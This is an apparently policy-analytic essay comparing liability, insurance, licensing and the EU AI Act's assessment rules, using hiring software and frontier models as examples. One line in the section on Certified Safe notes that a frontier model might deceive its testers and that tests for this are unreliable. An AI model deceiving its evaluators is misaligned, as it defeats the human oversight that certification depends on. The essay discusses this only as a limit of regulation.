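A company can aim for the required level of care only if it knows what a court will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, examine what happens when it doesn't. Let *C*(*x*) be the cost of care, *A*(*x*) the expected cost of accidents, and *R*(*x*) the chance that a court would later find care of *x* inadequate. The company minimises

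*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)·*A*(*x*)

Extra care reduces accidents and also makes the company less likely to be found negligent. If the company has only a vague idea of what the court will demand, a little more care hardly changes its chance of being found negligent, so it takes too little care. If it knows roughly what the court will demand, a little more care greatly reduces its chance of having to pay, so it takes more care than it should. In a working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little. They also expect too little care when further precautions are expensive or when the company thinks that courts will be lenient.

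A minimum safety standard always raises care in this model, so it helps when the company would otherwise take too little care and hurts when it would take too much. The best standard is again lower than the ideal level of care. This result assumes that the company expects courts never to accept less than the official minimum. Raising the minimum therefore makes the company expect a stricter court, and a standard set at the ideal level would lead it to take more care than is ideal.

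Frontier AI resembles the genetic engineering example because courts have had little opportunity to decide how much testing is reasonable. The model therefore supports a minimum standard even for a developer that can pay every claim. Shavell's model, by contrast, gives no reason for a minimum standard if that developer is also certain to be sued.

Unpredictable courts can also keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, imagine that some companies have safe designs that need no extra precautions and others have unsafe designs that do. After an accident, the court can see whether a company took precautions but may misjudge whether its design needed them. A company with a safe design may therefore abandon its project for fear that a court will wrongly blame it. This matters if the product would benefit people in ways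 the company can't charge for, as a new medicine might. A regulator can encourage the company to go ahead by examining the design first and limiting the company's liability if the design passes.

If the regulator never passes an unsafe design, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would remove liability for companies that pass. If it makes mistakes, they would still give those companies complete immunity when an unsafe product without precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, they would only reduce the damages for companies that pass, so that companies with unsafe designs still have some reason to stay out of the market.

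On this basis, they suggest that immunity could make sense for some very beneficial medicines but not for cars or aircraft. American law makes a different distinction. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that Food and Drug Administration approval pre-empts, or blocks, injury claims over medical devices, but in 2009 it decided the opposite for drugs.

A frontier model that helped someone cause a catastrophe would do far more harm than good, and a regulator would sometimes approve a dangerous model. These two points justify lower damages at most. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also leave the judgment-proof problem out of their model. A developer that could pay for only a fraction of the harm already has too little reason to take care, and lowering damages would weaken its incentive further.

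### Galle's case for acting early

Shavell's regulator does badly partly because it has to treat everyone alike. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, uses simulations to show that even modest advance information can greatly reduce this problem by letting the regulator sort companies into a few groups by risk and charge each group a different tax. Logue's 2016 response, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, reports that using three taxes in Galle's simulation produced only a quarter of the loss that a single tax did. In Shavell's example, too, separate standards for parties in the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the harm range would eliminate about four-fifths of the extra cost of a single standard compared with ideal care.

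Galle gives other reasons for acting early. Managers may ignore a penalty that will arrive after they have left the company, and companies facing penalties can lobby the government to drop them. Companies may also be unable to pay. Logue gives the example of a product with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per unit, but a company with only $2 million will count it as $20. An advance tax of $100 per unit would correct this. An order to spend $75 per unit on a safety device would also correct it, if the penalty for disobeying is large enough.

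Logue accepts the arguments about departing managers and companies that can't pay. On lobbying, he replies that permanent compensation schemes, such as the one for workplace injuries, pay out without a new political decision and create a large group of people who will defend them. He also warns that sorting companies into groups with different prices may work worse than charging a single price if many makers of unsafe products get into the low-risk group. Money spent on investigating an accident also pays for facts needed to decide how much the victim should receive.

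Logue still favours liability, alone or alongside rules, for large companies that understand their products better than the government does and can pay for the harm. A frontier developer fits this description for ordinary injuries, such as those of the patient who followed a chatbot's advice, but may not fit it for a catastrophe.

### Hiring software and frontier models

The main weakness of liability for hiring software is that few wrongly rejected applicants will sue and win. If, hypothetically, one in fifty did, the company could expect to pay only $20 for every $1,000 of harm.

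Ability to pay is less of a concern with a large employer, but a small software company that has sold the same faulty product to hundreds of employers could owe more than it owns. The company knows its software and the employer knows its applicants, but a regulator needs little of that knowledge to require a comparison of selection rates, which is also cheap. Neither approach therefore has a clear advantage on knowledge. A compulsory bias check combined with liability looks sensible, while the case for a full licensing regime is much weaker.

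The case for applying a rule to frontier models rests mainly on the size of the worst harms. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without any upper limit, and that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If a developer's insurance can fall short of a settlement that size, it could certainly fall short of a disaster costing tens of billions.

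The chance of a lawsuit varies more. An attack on a known company, such as the Hugging Face break-in, leaves an obvious victim and a trail of evidence. It may be much harder to show that a model helped a stranger build a weapon, especially if the stranger also used textbooks and other models. Administrative cost is a weak objection to a rule here because there are few frontier developers, and examining one of their models would cost very little compared with a $55 billion loss.

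The regulator's main weakness is that it knows less than the developer, which has the model, the test results and the staff who built it. A government may still know things that the developer doesn't, such as what has gone wrong at rival companies or what its intelligence agencies have learned about people seeking weapons. Shavell's account of a regulator with private information fits this situation reasonably well. But the formula for *p*(*x*) assumes that somebody knows how much each precaution reduces the danger, and nobody knows this for the worst harms from frontier AI. Weil's punitive damages face the same difficulty.

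### Can legislators foresee what AI will do?

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) think that too little is known for most advance rules for AI to work. They were writing in November 2023 about the draft EU AI Act, which attached duties to particular uses of AI. To write such a law, legislators have to work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They consider this unmanageable for a technology with so many uses, including some that nobody has invented yet. They note that since the 1990s governments have generally made internet companies liable only after an actual breach of the law.

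They also criticise individual duties in the draft. The draft required training data to be complete and free of errors, but a developer can check this only if it already has a good idea of the truth the data should represent. Facts also change, so a dataset that was accurate when training began becomes outdated. The draft relied on human overseers to catch mistakes, yet people react slowly and can't review every output of a large system.

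Kretschmer and colleagues would instead allocate liability according to where the problem with the data came from and whether the system is continually updated. In their example of a car park that reads number plates, the developer would be responsible for updating the system if the country changed its plate design, and the car park's operator for stopping people who use fake plates. If people deliberately fed bad data to a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company offering it would share liability. Both would have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer couldn't transfer this duty to its customers by contract. Kretschmer and colleagues would still let society ban some systems in advance.

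A developer that can't transfer a duty by contract can still raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other businesses. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety but also reduces the profits that pay for that investment, so liability could increase or decrease safety investment overall. In one version of the model, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety investment changes.

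Unforeseeable uses also weaken the case for liability, though less so. As Logue points out, liability leaves the company to predict its product's consequences and choose precautions in advance. A developer that can't foresee a use can't take specific precautions against it, and can only test more widely, restrict access, buy insurance or hold the product back. Liability still doesn't require anyone to list the dangers first, an advantage Weil stresses. But the scheme Kretschmer and colleagues propose doesn't deal with a developer that can't pay.

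Their objection is also strongest against rules organised by use. A rule could instead require tests for specific abilities, such as hacking, whatever customers intend to do with the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more broadly that even sophisticated checks can't reliably predict harms that emerge only in use. It opposes relying on prevention alone and calls for more attention to what happens after harm, so its argument is compatible with using both approaches.

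### Can an insurer do the checking?

A company pays for insurance before any harm occurs, so it has a reason to be careful from the start if its insurer charges careful companies less. Logue compares such premiums to a tax on risk set by the market rather than the government. Insurers have a commercial reason to price risk accurately and may have better data on accidents than a regulator.

However, the companies that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward liability they could never have paid themselves. The law would therefore have to make insurance compulsory. The insurer must also be able to observe how careful its customer is. It can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but not how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. If it can't tell, insurance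 may make the company less careful because someone else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

An insurer covering hiring software could ask for selection rates every year, and many similar claims would eventually help it set prices. It would have no such record for AI catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) nevertheless argues that insurers could be especially useful for catastrophic risks, because ordinary market pressure does little to control such risks and people tend to misjudge them. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research, and acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

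Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout doesn't expect this arrangement to develop without government intervention.

Recent reports support that expectation. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI and customers can't be sure what they cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation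 and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper AI insurance market in the United States. For now, few AI companies are likely to face a demanding check from an insurer unless the law requires one.

Compulsory insurance would only partly solve the problem, even if the insurer could observe care perfectly. In the invented case, adding $5 billion of insurance to the developer's $10 billion would raise its spending on care from $62.1 million to $66.2 million. Enough insurance to cover the full $55 billion would raise it to $79.2 million, still less than the ideal $86.1 million, because insurance doesn't change the 50% chance that nobody sues.

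A legislature would also have to decide what happens if no insurer will cover a developer. Logue notes that most American states have set up special pools for high-risk drivers so that insurers' refusals don't keep them off the road. A similar pool for frontier developers would keep them in business but remove insurers' power to stop a release. If refusals were final, insurers would in effect be licensing authorities and would have to decide which tests a model must pass.

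## What must assessment before release include?

An insurer, regulator or developer deciding on a release needs more than a good test. A regime that controls what reaches the public has nine parts: a trigger, a standard, evidence, an assessor, a burden of proof, an authority that can refuse, rules for updates, monitoring and penalties. If any part is missing, a company may be able to sell biased hiring software because no rule forbids it or because no one notices the violation.

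### Trigger, standard and evidence

The trigger determines which systems need an assessment. If it is vague, the company selling the screening software can argue that its product only sorts applications and that the recruiter makes the decision. Medical software companies have faced the same temptation. Nextgov's *How Do You Regulate a Self-Improving Algorithm?* (2017) describes WinterLight Labs, a Canadian start-up whose software analysed speech for signs of conditions such as early Alzheimer's disease. Its chief executive didn't know when the software would be ready for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the fallback plan was to market it as a screening tool, which doesn't claim to diagnose.

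Marketing triggers assessment for drugs, because a manufacturer can't promote a drug to doctors until the FDA has approved it. The AI Now Institute finds this trigger hard to apply to AI, since many companies build systems for their own use or adapt systems they have bought. Exempting software built for internal use would let an employer avoid assessment by writing its own screening software, but including it would make Walmart count as an AI company.

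A trigger can instead depend on computing power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a large computing threshold. Developers know how much computing they plan to use before training starts, and few models would reach the threshold, so the authority could examine each one closely. But the screening software would never reach it, however many applicants it rejected. The AI Now Institute criticised the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, because it was just above the largest model then in use and so exempted every existing system from the order's reporting duties.

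The standard sets the pass mark, without which the company could report that its software selects half as many women as men and still sell it. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, suggests requiring, with 95% confidence, that hiring software not underrepresent any protected group among the selected applicants by more than 20%. This follows US employment guidance, under which a selection test generally has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In testing, the screening software selected 30% of men and 29% of women, a ratio of 97%, but the rate for women later fell to 20%, which lowered the ratio to 67%.

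Software that picked applicants at random would also pass Tutt's test, so a standard has to cover both whether the product does harm and whether it works. The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected effectiveness, whereas the FDA considers the two together, because nobody can decide whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing what the drug achieves. The company would have to show that the applicants the screening software prefers do the job better than those it rejects.

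The company then needs to test enough people. Suppose it tested the software on 100 men and 100 women, and the software selected 30 of the men and 29 of the women. With samples this small, the company could rule out only ratios below about 67% at 95% confidence, so it wouldn't have shown that the true ratio is above 80%. To show that with the same selection rates, it would need to test about 360 men and 360 women.

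Who chooses what to measure also matters. FDA staff and drug companies agree on end points, the outcomes that determine whether a trial has succeeded. Without such an agreement, the software company could measure ten outcomes and report only the two most flattering. When the real outcome takes too long to observe, the FDA may accept a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour instead of a remission. A hiring assessment could similarly use performance ratings after six months instead of five years, but early ratings may predict later performance poorly, and the managers who wrote them may have been biased.

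AI companies often prefer red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Now Institute objects that it lets the company choose the methods and measures and doesn't show whether the product works.

### Assessor, burden of proof and authority

To check a system properly, an assessor needs the software, the test data and the results for each applicant, because the software company's summary alone lets them check little more than the arithmetic. The assessor must also be free to report bad news. The AI Now Institute warns that consulting firms often work for a regulator and the companies it regulates at the same time. Assessing AI can create another conflict of interest, since assessors may have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products that also need checking.

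A common objection is that regulators don't know enough. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Federal Regulation of Medical Algorithms* (2018) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that the FDA lacked the computer science expertise to apply its rules to medical algorithms, and so could discourage useful innovation. Price's *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) proposes that companies disclose information so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate the algorithms too. Employers could do some of this evaluation for hiring software, but their interests differ from the applicants'. An employer that hires good people may never learn, or care, whom the software wrongly rejected, whereas a hospital with a bad diagnostic tool sees its patients get worse.

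Expertise also costs money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, which then did much of the US enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. By one 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites, fees from applicant companies paid for 65% of the FDA's work. These fees pay for reviewers, but the FDA negotiates them with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spent their money and whether it met its deadlines. The AI Now Institute thinks this gives companies leverage over the agency. A legislature could reduce this leverage by setting the fees itself.

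When the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in the test on 100 men and 100 women, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the authority has to prove that the software is biased, it will fail, and the company can keep selling. If the company has to prove that the software meets the standard, it will also fail, and it will have to collect more data before it can sell. The burden of proof also determines who pays for the extra testing.

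Unless an authority can refuse approval, a developer can release a system despite a damning assessment. Some current bills would give governments that power over frontier models. An authority can also approve a product with conditions. Tutt's example is a self-driving system that its maker may sell for cruise control on highways but not for other roads. An authority might approve the screening software for warehouse jobs, where the company has tested it, and forbid its use for choosing managers. In the United States, the law would have to spell out such powers, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. A developer could therefore challenge any power that the legislature had left unclear.

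### Updates, monitoring and penalties

Without a rule for updates, a company can win approval for one version and sell another. But if every change needs a new approval, the company may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. WinterLight's chief executive didn't know whether the company could keep changing its product after approval. Drug regulators have less trouble with this because a pill's formula doesn't change every few weeks.

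One solution is to require a new review only for important changes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) suggests treating AI agents rather like investment funds, which need authorisation before they can operate in Spain and the UK. Material retraining or a jump in ability would trigger another review, though somebody would still have to define "material". For the screening software, a workable rule might be to repeat the selection test after every update and require a full review if the ratio between groups moves by more than five percentage points.

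Monitoring would show that the women's selection rate had fallen to 20% after the employer changed its advertising. The FDA relies partly on passive surveillance, meaning reports from doctors, insurers and drug companies. It also carries out active surveillance, searching electronic health records for signs that a drug is hurting people. Passive surveillance would work badly for hiring, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell that the software was at fault. Employers would therefore have to submit their selection rates regularly.

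Finally, a company that faces no penalty can skip all of this. The FDA can impose large fines, but its other powers may matter more to a company. It can refuse to approve the company's next drug, have border officials detain its products, and ban individuals from the industry, sometimes permanently. Drug companies generally need repeated approvals, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A software company with one product and no plans for another would have less to lose.

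### Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing proposal

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, combine most of these parts in a single scheme. The law would presume that a high-risk AI system is unlawful until its provider shows that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. For the screening software, this would mean roughly that:

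- outsiders can't tamper with the scores or steal the applications
- the software doesn't disadvantage women or other protected groups
- its data are correct and its predictions are good
- it uses only information relevant to the job
- the employer can put mistakes right when an applicant challenges them.

The provider would have to justify the system, not just explain it. An explanation might be that the software rejected an applicant because of a two-year gap in her career. This could be true and the decision still unfair, since women more often take time off to look after children. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that a justification needs a norm and proof that the system complies with it. In this example, the provider would have to show that career gaps predict poor job performance, and that counting them against applicants is lawful and fair.

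They take their norms mainly from the principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One of these, data minimisation, allows an organisation to process only the data it needs for its purpose. An employer looking for the best candidate doesn't need to know an applicant's religion, ethnic origin or likelihood of taking maternity leave. Another, purpose limitation, would require the provider to show that it hadn't reused software built for a different purpose.

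Malgieri and Pasquale accept that it may be nearly impossible to explain a particular decision by a deep learning system. A provider can still test whether the system's decisions are accurate and whether they disadvantage a group, just as a drug company can show that a drug works before anyone fully understands how.

The provider would publish its justification, or at least a summary. A rejected applicant could then use it to contest the decision, complain to a regulator or sue, which would help because many claims fail for lack of proof. Malgieri and Pasquale criticise the European Commission's draft AI Act for keeping the equivalent documents confidential. They call the draft's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal requirements, a "timid" step in the right direction.

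It is less clear which systems the scheme would cover. The 2023 paper takes its definition of high risk from the draft AI Act, whose list includes employment, education and law enforcement, but in places it calls for extending the duty to all AI systems. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), which sets out an earlier version, has providers first assess their own systems' risk and certify the result. They would apply to an authority for approval only if that assessment showed a high risk. This would keep the number of applications manageable, but it would also let providers decide first whether they need a licence.

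### Why not wait and punish?

Malgieri and Pasquale give several reasons for not relying on sanctions after harm. Regulators have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and opaque systems make violations hard to find. Lawsuits can take years, during which a harmful product may spread. A large company may treat a modest fine as a business expense. They also think money can't make up for some of the wrongs AI may cause.

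Malgieri and Pasquale argue that a late ban can itself do harm. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an order against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, and in March it issued one against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale consider both orders justified. But people had come to depend on the services by then, and the bans reportedly caused many users emotional distress or similar harm. Leaving the services in place would have exposed people to the dangers that had prompted the orders. They argue that the authority would have avoided this dilemma by requiring proof of safety before launch.

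The evidence of harm from the bans is thin. Malgieri and Pasquale cite two press reports, both about Replika. Judging by its headline, one is about users whose AI companions had suddenly begun rejecting them sexually, not about losing access under an Italian order. Still, taking away a product is plausibly more painful than never having offered it, particularly if it was designed to become someone's friend.

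A licence wouldn't remove the dilemma entirely. If a fault shows up only in use, the authority still has to choose between suspending a service that people depend on and leaving them at risk. This is one reason Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing to complement liability rather than replace it. A company might also meet the standard to get its licence and then fall below it. They suggest regular audits and licence renewals, like those for older drivers, with regulators and courts still able to act after harm.

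### Small firms, large firms and free speech

Licensing could be a heavy burden on small companies. Suppose a license application costs $500,000. A company that screens 10 million job applicants can recover the cost by charging five cents per applicant, but one that screens 100,000 has to charge $5. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. They would extend licensing to smaller companies and less worrying uses only gradually, if at all. They wouldn't exempt small companies altogether, though, because a start-up that scores students or sorts people by their biometric data can do serious damage.

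The same costs could protect large companies from competition. Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for it in 2023. The AI Now Institute, which is generally sympathetic to assessment before release, asks whether such a scheme would favour established companies, and considers the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Starting with the largest companies reduces this problem, at least until a growing rival reaches the threshold. A cheap, standard test would help more. Comparing selection rates needn't cost close to $500,000, although proving that the software predicts job performance could be expensive.

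In the United States, companies may also argue that licensing restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, which limits when and where people march, whatever their opinions. They point out that US law has long restricted what credit reports may contain, and that no free speech challenge to those restrictions has succeeded. In a case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, an Illinois court applied a less demanding constitutional test than it would apply to a law aimed at particular opinions.

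These comparisons are stronger for the screening software than for a chatbot. A selection score looks much like a credit score. A chatbot, however, produces text, so an authority that decides whether its answers are safe or accurate comes close to judging their content. The AI Now Institute notes that social media regulation faces the same difficulty. A duty to publish factual information about a product may survive a legal challenge more easily than a duty to get permission.

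Licensing by purpose might make some bans unnecessary. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which machine learning detected tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. An authority could license healthcare providers to use this method for early diagnosis and refuse a licence to anyone who would use it to discriminate, such as an employer looking for reasons to reject people.

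### How drug approval works

The FDA's approval of drugs is the fullest existing model of assessment before release. Much of it was developed in response to two disasters, the first in 1937. That year an American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The following year, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

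The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug and didn't require companies to show that the drug worked. As Tutt recounts, doctors could also give an unapproved drug to any number of patients if they called it an experiment. An American company used this loophole to distribute tens of thousands of doses of thalidomide, a sedative, before it had applied for approval. The FDA then delayed its decision for a year, during which it emerged that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with disabilities. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials, required proof of efficacy and gave the FDA 180 days to decide. A frontier developer would be using much the same loophole if it used an unassessed model throughout its own business, or offered it to millions of people as a "preview".

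Today a company first studies a drug's dosage and toxicity without giving it to patients. It then needs special authorisation to test the drug on volunteers, and runs several phases of trials that may eventually involve thousands of participants. If a trial goes badly, the company can stop before exposing more people. The company submits all its results, and a team of FDA experts usually takes six to ten months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Surveillance continues after the drug goes on sale, and patients can still sue.

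The AI Now Institute sees the production of knowledge as one of the FDA's main achievements. Companies investigated how their drugs worked because they couldn't sell them otherwise, and the FDA now publishes part of what they submit. With that information, a doctor can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. Hiring software has no equivalent of the doctor, a professional whose duty is to the person affected and who can refuse to use the product.

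### Where the comparison breaks down

Screening software, like a drug, has a stated use, so an assessor can agree with the company on what counts as success and test for it. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer can't list everything customers will do with it. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks drug-style approval fits finished applications best. For the underlying models, it would at least require documentation, including of the training data, so that companies building on them can assess their own products. It also suggests drawing on other fields, such as financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. When its researchers asked a group of experts whether AI needs an FDA, many said no, or at least not in that exact form.

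*Certified Safe* is more favorable to approving the models themselves, but it bases its proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. Frontier models, like aircraft, are few and expensive, and their developers follow similar steps from design to prototype to product. The proposed process would also start much earlier than drug approval, because someone can steal a dangerous model as soon as it exists.

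| Stage | Drug approval | Frontier models under *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main risk begins | The company studies toxicity and gets authorisation for human trials | The authority reviews the planned model, its predicted abilities and its security, and authorises training |
| Development | The company runs trials in phases | The authority monitors training and sets requirements, and the developer plans an experiment for each |
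| Decision | FDA experts weigh benefits against risks | The authority verifies the experiments and specifies how the developer may deploy the model |
| Afterwards | Surveillance and recalls | Continuing safety and security duties, with the power to order a recall |

*Certified Safe* acknowledges major obstacles to its scheme. A developer might deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company. The authority would also need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test each one, and neither exists yet. Aircraft engineers know how much load a wing must bear and can test it by bending it until it breaks. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model that might deceive its testers, and tests of such behaviour are unreliable. For now, an authority could approve a frontier model for passing the available tests, but that approval would be a much weaker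 guarantee than an aircraft certificate.

AI models also differ from aircraft in how they can be recalled. In 2024 American regulators grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked it. A developer can similarly switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

### The two approval errors

An authority can approve something harmful, or it can delay or refuse something useful. Let *r* be the chance that a product is harmful, *H* the cost of approving it if it is, and *B* the benefit that people miss if the authority refuses a useful product. Approval does more good than harm on average if

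*r*·*H* < (1 − *r*)·*B*

which is the same as saying that *r* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If each error would cost $10 million, the authority should approve any product with less than a 50% chance of being harmful.

Officials may apply a stricter rule because they expect more blame for approving a harmful product than for rejecting or delaying a useful one. Journalists can name the people killed by an approved drug and the official who signed the approval, but nobody can tell which patients would have lived if a useful drug had arrived a year earlier. Suppose officials expect five times as much blame for approving a harmful product. They will act as if *H* were $50 million and refuse any product with more than a one in six chance of being harmful. They would reject a product with a 30% chance of being harmful, although approving it would be worth $4 million on average.

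The FDA's history fits this account fairly well. As Tutt describes, public health disasters repeatedly led Congress to give the agency more power, and its delay over thalidomide helped make its reputation. But industry and Congress also pushed for faster decisions, and the 21st Century Cures Act allowed companies to submit observational studies instead of full clinical trials in some circumstances. Critics of AI licensing also stress the harm of delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation".

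With hiring software, officials could face more blame for delaying a product than for approving a biased one. Most people whom a biased product wrongly rejects don't know it, while a company waiting for approval knows what the delay is costing and can complain to a minister. An official who wants to avoid complaints might therefore approve too many products.

Being strict with a frontier model may be right even if officials don't care about blame. If the possible harm is 99 times the benefit, the formula allows approval only when the chance of harm is below 1%, but nobody can estimate such a chance with much confidence. A powerful model may also have very large benefits, for instance if it speeds up medical research, and a larger *B* raises the acceptable risk.

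An authority can limit the damage from both errors by approving a product in stages, as drug regulators do with trials. It could let ten employers use the screening software for six months, require them to report their selection rates, and then decide whether to allow wider sales. A mistake would affect thousands of applicants instead of millions, and the company would earn some money in the meantime. Releasing a frontier model to a few customers first would also reveal many ordinary faults. It would do little about theft, because a thief can copy the whole model however few customers it has.

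## How does the EU's compulsory assessment work?

The EU AI Act requires assessment of many AI systems before release, but it isn't the licensing regime that Malgieri and Pasquale wanted. A company selling hiring software will assess its own product and can then sell it without anyone's permission. A frontier developer has to evaluate its most capable models but doesn't have to wait for approval either.

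The Act is also not fully in force. Its rules on hiring software were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It amended the Act to postpone those rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
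| Bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
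| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have made the rules apply once standards and guidance were available, or by the two new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which means the rules could start before the standards are finished.

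### Is the software high-risk?

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "CV-sorting software" as an example.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. If the company sells its product as a general document sorter and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original company must normally help by providing documentation and technical access. Under the omnibus, it is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A statement in the terms of use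 could therefore leave an employer responsible for software it can't examine.

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 6* page, from its online edition of the Act, lists four grounds for an exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

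The last ground does not exempt the company's system, even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. Under draft European Commission guidance, a job-matching tool is not exempt either, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The law firm Faegre Drinker lists tools that fall outside the high-risk rules, such as one that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording.

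In borderline cases, the provider can "self-declare" that its system isn't high-risk, as the law firm Freshfields puts it. It has to document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that asks for them. The Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement. The omnibus kept it but deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of why the provider thinks the exemption applies, so the public will see which exemption a provider has claimed but not its reasons.

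The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May.

### From risk management to the CE mark

Once its software counts as high-risk, the company must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use. It identifies the foreseeable risks, reduces them, and tests the software against measures and thresholds set in advance. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The draft demanded perfect data, and the quoted qualification addresses part of Kretschmer and colleagues' objection to it.

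The company also has to look for bias. Comparing men with women is legally simple, but comparing ethnic groups requires data that EU privacy law specially protects. The Act lets the company use this data if it can't detect the bias in any other way, such as with artificial data, and if it deletes the protected data afterwards. The omnibus extended this permission to employers and to providers of systems that aren't high-risk, under the same conditions.

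Further duties cover technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers, accuracy and cybersecurity. The design must also allow human oversight, so a recruiter must be able to understand the software's limits and overrule it.

None of these rules specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The screening software would fail Tutt's test once the women's selection rate had dropped, but under the AI Act the company sets the threshold and has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. An authority can later disagree with that judgment, and discrimination law still applies.

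Before selling the software, the company has to show that it meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two procedures for listed uses. Hiring software goes through internal control, which involves no outsider. The company:

- verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, meets the Act's requirements
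- checks the technical documentation to see whether the software complies
- confirms that the way it developed the software, and plans to monitor it, matches the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers the product in the EU database. The same mark appears on toys and electrical goods. On hiring software, it means that the company says it has complied, though an employer might assume that a laboratory has tested the product.

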